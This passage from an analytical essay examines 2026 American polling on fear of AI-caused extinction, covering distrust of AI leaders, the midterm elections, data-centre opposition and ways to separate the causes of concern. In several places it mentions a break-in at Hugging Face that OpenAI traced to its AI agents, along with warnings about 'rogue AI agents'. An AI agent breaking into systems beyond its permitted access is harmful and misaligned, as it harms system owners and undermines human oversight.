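Political signals were mixed, however. Steve Bannon, a close ally of Trump, appeared with the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders at a forum in Washington on 15 September that called for a stronger response to AI. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* describes the event. It also reports that about two thirds of Democrats in an Associated Press poll were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from half when the same question was asked in 2025. Since that concern has nothing to do with extinction, Democrats' growing fear of extinction may be part of a general turn against AI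 rather than a response to arguments about that danger.

### Distrust of the people who gave the warnings

Some of the most prominent warnings came from people the public does not trust. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none at all. Only 3% had a lot. Yet 73% in the same poll were concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

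These two groups must overlap heavily. Even if everyone who did not express distrust was concerned, they would account for only 26 of the 73 percentage points. The other 47 points must come from people who distrust the companies' leaders, so at least 64% of the distrustful were still concerned.

Distrust of AI companies' leaders may even have made people worry more. Someone who thinks that a company's leaders are reckless or greedy has good reason to fear the powerful technology they are building, in addition to the leaders' own warnings about it. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm.

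People may also believe a warning from someone they don't trust. Amodei was asking for limits on his own industry, and people may take a statement more seriously when it goes against the speaker's interest. Others hear his warning as advertising, because it implies that the product is powerful enough to frighten its makers. The researcher who resigned had a stronger claim to sincerity because he gave up his job. None of the polls measured whether Americans believed him more than Amodei, so it is unclear how much his resignation affected opinion.

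Quinnipiac's question was also about trust in general. A person might distrust company leaders to put safety before profit but still believe them when they say their systems are dangerous. To test whether people believe a warning less when it comes from company leaders, a pollster would have to show them the same warning from different speakers. The Engagious dial tests did not do this, because they replaced the company heads with an account of the break-in.

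Politicians were not obviously more trusted. In AP-NORC's poll, about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI, and 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling it. That limits how much his dismissal of the warnings could have reassured the country overall, though it could still have influenced his supporters.

### The midterm elections and the November polls

Before the break-in, AI ranked very low among voters' priorities. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) asked voters for the biggest and second biggest issues facing the country. AI was the first choice of 1% and the second choice of 3%, while 46% put the cost of living first or second. In The Argument's poll a few weeks earlier, 6% put AI in their top two.

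The break-in at Hugging Face could have been the kind of event that Lakshya Jain, the magazine's pollster, expected to change public opinion, although it did not hurt ordinary people. Voters had an early chance to react in the midterm elections on 3 November.

There is no sign that AI became a much more important issue to voters. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that the economy led in Pew's early October poll. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI.

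The largest survey, conducted on election day, covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). About four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and three in ten named the state of democracy, according to Mediafax's *Americanii s-au întors împotriva lui Trump*, a Romanian report on the results. That leaves about 30% for all other issues, including health care, immigration and AI. AI's share could have risen from 1% to 4% without showing in these figures, but AI did not become a leading issue.

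Young voters were less likely to back House Republicans than they had been to back Trump in 2024, and young people are also the most negative about AI. But the campaign took place during an unpopular war with Iran and high inflation, so linking the drop in support to views on AI would require further evidence.

AI featured in the campaign, mostly because of the large data centres that run it. MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) reports that campaigns and outside groups spent more than $45 million between January and early September on advertisements that mentioned data centres. The advertising may have made some aspects of AI more important to voters, but voters who are angry about a noisy data centre near their homes are not necessarily worried about human extinction.

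Reuters/Ipsos questioned 1,705 adults in a poll that ended on 9 November. The Straits Times' *Most Americans want new Democratic Congress to end Trump's Iran war* reports that nine in ten wanted the new Congress to focus on the cost of living in its first 100 days, and that fewer wanted it to focus on regulating AI. Respondents could support several issues, so many may still have wanted action on AI. When asked about the parties, 28% said the Democrats had the better approach to regulating AI and 20% said the Republicans did, while the rest were unsure or chose neither.

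In a Reuters/Ipsos survey in November, 56% of registered voters disapproved of Trump's handling of AI and 26% approved (EconoTimes, *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). AP-NORC had found 67% disapproval in October, but among all adults, so the lower November figure does not mean that his rating had improved.

These November results concern politicians and priorities, so they provide little evidence about whether fear of extinction lasted. The October poll provides slightly more. In mid-September, 37% of Politico's respondents thought AI posed a significant risk to humanity or would almost certainly destroy it, and a month later 33% of ABC's respondents saw a high risk of extinction. The questions differed, but the similar figures make it less likely that belief in the danger collapsed within weeks. It could still weaken later if no catastrophe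 follows and people come to see the warnings as false alarms.

The low ranking of AI fits the message tests in which warnings about extinction moved people least. It may also simply reflect rising prices during the campaign, since even people who believe a warning about the next decade may worry more about this month's bills.

### Five possible causes

Even where concern rose, at least five things could have caused it: the incidents, the warnings from insiders, fear for jobs, anger about data centres and cues from politicians. Most of these reached the public in the same few months.

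The effects of the incidents and the warnings are especially hard to separate because each made the other more believable, and news reports often mentioned both. Quinnipiac introduced its September results with a reference to warnings about "rogue AI agents", a phrase that can describe something that has happened as well as a prediction. A rise in concern counts most clearly against the claim about unexplained warnings if the insiders' statements alone caused the rise.

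In June, Pew Research Center had already found rising worry about job losses, especially among young adults. In the CBS survey, people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about other aspects of AI. People who lose faith in AI because of its effect on work might be more willing to believe it is dangerous in other ways. Equally, some people may dislike AI in general and answer every question about it accordingly.

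Opposition to data centres had also increased before the September warnings. PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* cites Annenberg Public Policy Center polls in which opposition rose from 49% early in the year to 61% in the summer. Annenberg's summer survey ended on 19 July, the day before OpenAI traced the break-in to its agents. If that survey is the source of the 61%, neither OpenAI's finding nor the insiders' September warnings can explain the increase.

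Writers disagree about whether opposition to data centres has much to do with fear of extinction. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* argues that the two are separate forms of hostility to AI. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* connects the opposition to electricity bills and the cost of living, but also to wider fears that AI will take jobs and leave people with less control. The published totals do not show whether the people who oppose data centres are the ones who became more worried about extinction, but pollsters could check this.

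Questioning the same people several times is a better way to find out what changed their minds than asking them directly, because they may not know. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) already does this with an online panel. Of the 1,320 adults in its summer survey, 1,241 had also taken part in February or March. If it questioned them again about extinction, it could compare those who had heard of the break-in with those who had heard only of the resignation or Amodei's essay. The groups would still differ in other ways, since people who follow technology news closely differ from those who don't.

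Comparing countries could also narrow down the causes. Britons heard about the same break-in and resignation, but had no midterm elections and less reason to take their cues from Trump. If a question that YouGov repeated in both countries showed concern about extinction rising as much in Britain as in the United States, American party politics could not be the main cause. A much smaller rise in Britain would suggest that the campaign, or local anger about data centres, had done more to worry Americans than the warnings had.
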